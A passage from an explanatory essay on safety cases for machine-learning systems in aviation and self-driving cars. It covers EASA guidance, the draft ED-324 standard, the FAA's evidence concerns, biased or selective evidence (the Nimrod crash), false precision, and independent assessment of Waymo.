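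EASA is still developing its guidance. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a draft third edition of its guidance (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. Comments closed on 12 August.

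### ED-324 is still a draft

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing an aviation standard for learned components, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It would add a process for data, training and testing, and leave the existing standards for ordinary software and hardware in place. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) says that the first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. It does not apply above Level C, so it excludes components whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects.

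That presentation gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the target to the third quarter. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still listed the standard as a draft and gave a new target of 31 December. Drafters had about 1,800 comments to address from the first American ballot alone.

The FAA has a more basic objection than the delay. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is concerned that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on how well the finished network performs. The FAA wants evidence about the network itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. This seems right, because a careful process can still produce a network that misses aircraft. But test results also depend on how the developer collected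 the data, so the FAA can't ignore the process.

The FAA worked with Collins Aerospace on a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and they agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The network is at Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, so the agreement is a useful first case but offers little guidance for a network that controls the aircraft.

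### Confirmation bias and selected evidence

People who set out to argue that a vehicle is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. They left many hazards unresolved and missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

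Waymo tries to reduce this bias by separating the people who write its safety case from those who develop and run its safety methods. The people responsible for those methods check the text for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias. This is better than letting engineers judge their own work, but the reviewers are internal, so they may share the company's assumptions and its interest in releasing the system.

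Developers also choose which evidence to present. Suppose a company tests its car at 20 intersections and reports only the 18 where it did well. Every figure in the safety case could be correct, but the two missing intersections might be the only ones with fast traffic coming over a hill. The company could make its evidence more credible by choosing the intersections before testing and reporting every result.

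### False precision and known defects

A safety case can make a number look more certain than it is. Suppose a developer predicts 0.42 injury crashes per million left turns, with a sampling error of 0.02, which is well below its limit of 0.5. If the prediction assumes that one in 200 cases of hard braking leads to an injury crash, but the true proportion is one in 100, the true crash rate is 0.84. Waymo's qualitative approach avoids this false precision but makes the final judgement harder for an outsider to check.

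Developers can also use a favourable average as an excuse not to fix a known defect. Koopman and Widen would add constraints beyond low total harm. Under these constraints, a car that can't detect motorcycles in low sun should not make left turns in those conditions, even if the fleet injures few people overall.

Favarò and colleagues reply that it is wrong to treat averages and acceptable behaviour in individual events as alternatives, because a developer needs evidence of both. Koopman and Widen could agree, but it is harder to decide what to do when the two kinds of evidence conflict. A constraint would rule out the unsafe turns, whereas under Waymo's guidelines its safety board would decide. When Waymo's cars were passing school buses, the board considered how often human drivers do the same.

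A developer can decide whether to run the fleet at all by comparing it with human drivers. To decide whether to tolerate a particular defect, the developer should compare the fleet with and without the available remedy. If rerouting cars at sunset adds two minutes to a few trips and prevents serious injuries, it is worth doing even if the fleet is already much safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen's position is harder to defend if the only remedy is to stop the whole service, because some passengers would then drive themselves and cause more crashes.

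### What outside assessors have found

Among independent assessments, the insurance institute's study supported Waymo's claim of fewer crashes, while the Austin school district's reports undermined its claim to have fixed the school-bus problem. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that the study covers only collisions and leaves out cars that block emergency vehicles, park in bike lanes or pass school buses.

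These outsiders worked mostly from crash reports and road incidents after the cars were in service. An assessor who could read the full safety case might find problems before release. Waymo's chief safety officer told the US Senate in February 2026 that the company's safety work had recently undergone an independent audit, according to Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026). Without published findings, an audit gives the public little reason to change its view.

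Independence also isn't enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had approved the work without reading the reports. To judge the left-turn case properly, an assessor would need to choose some of the test intersections, see every result, and be able to delay the release.
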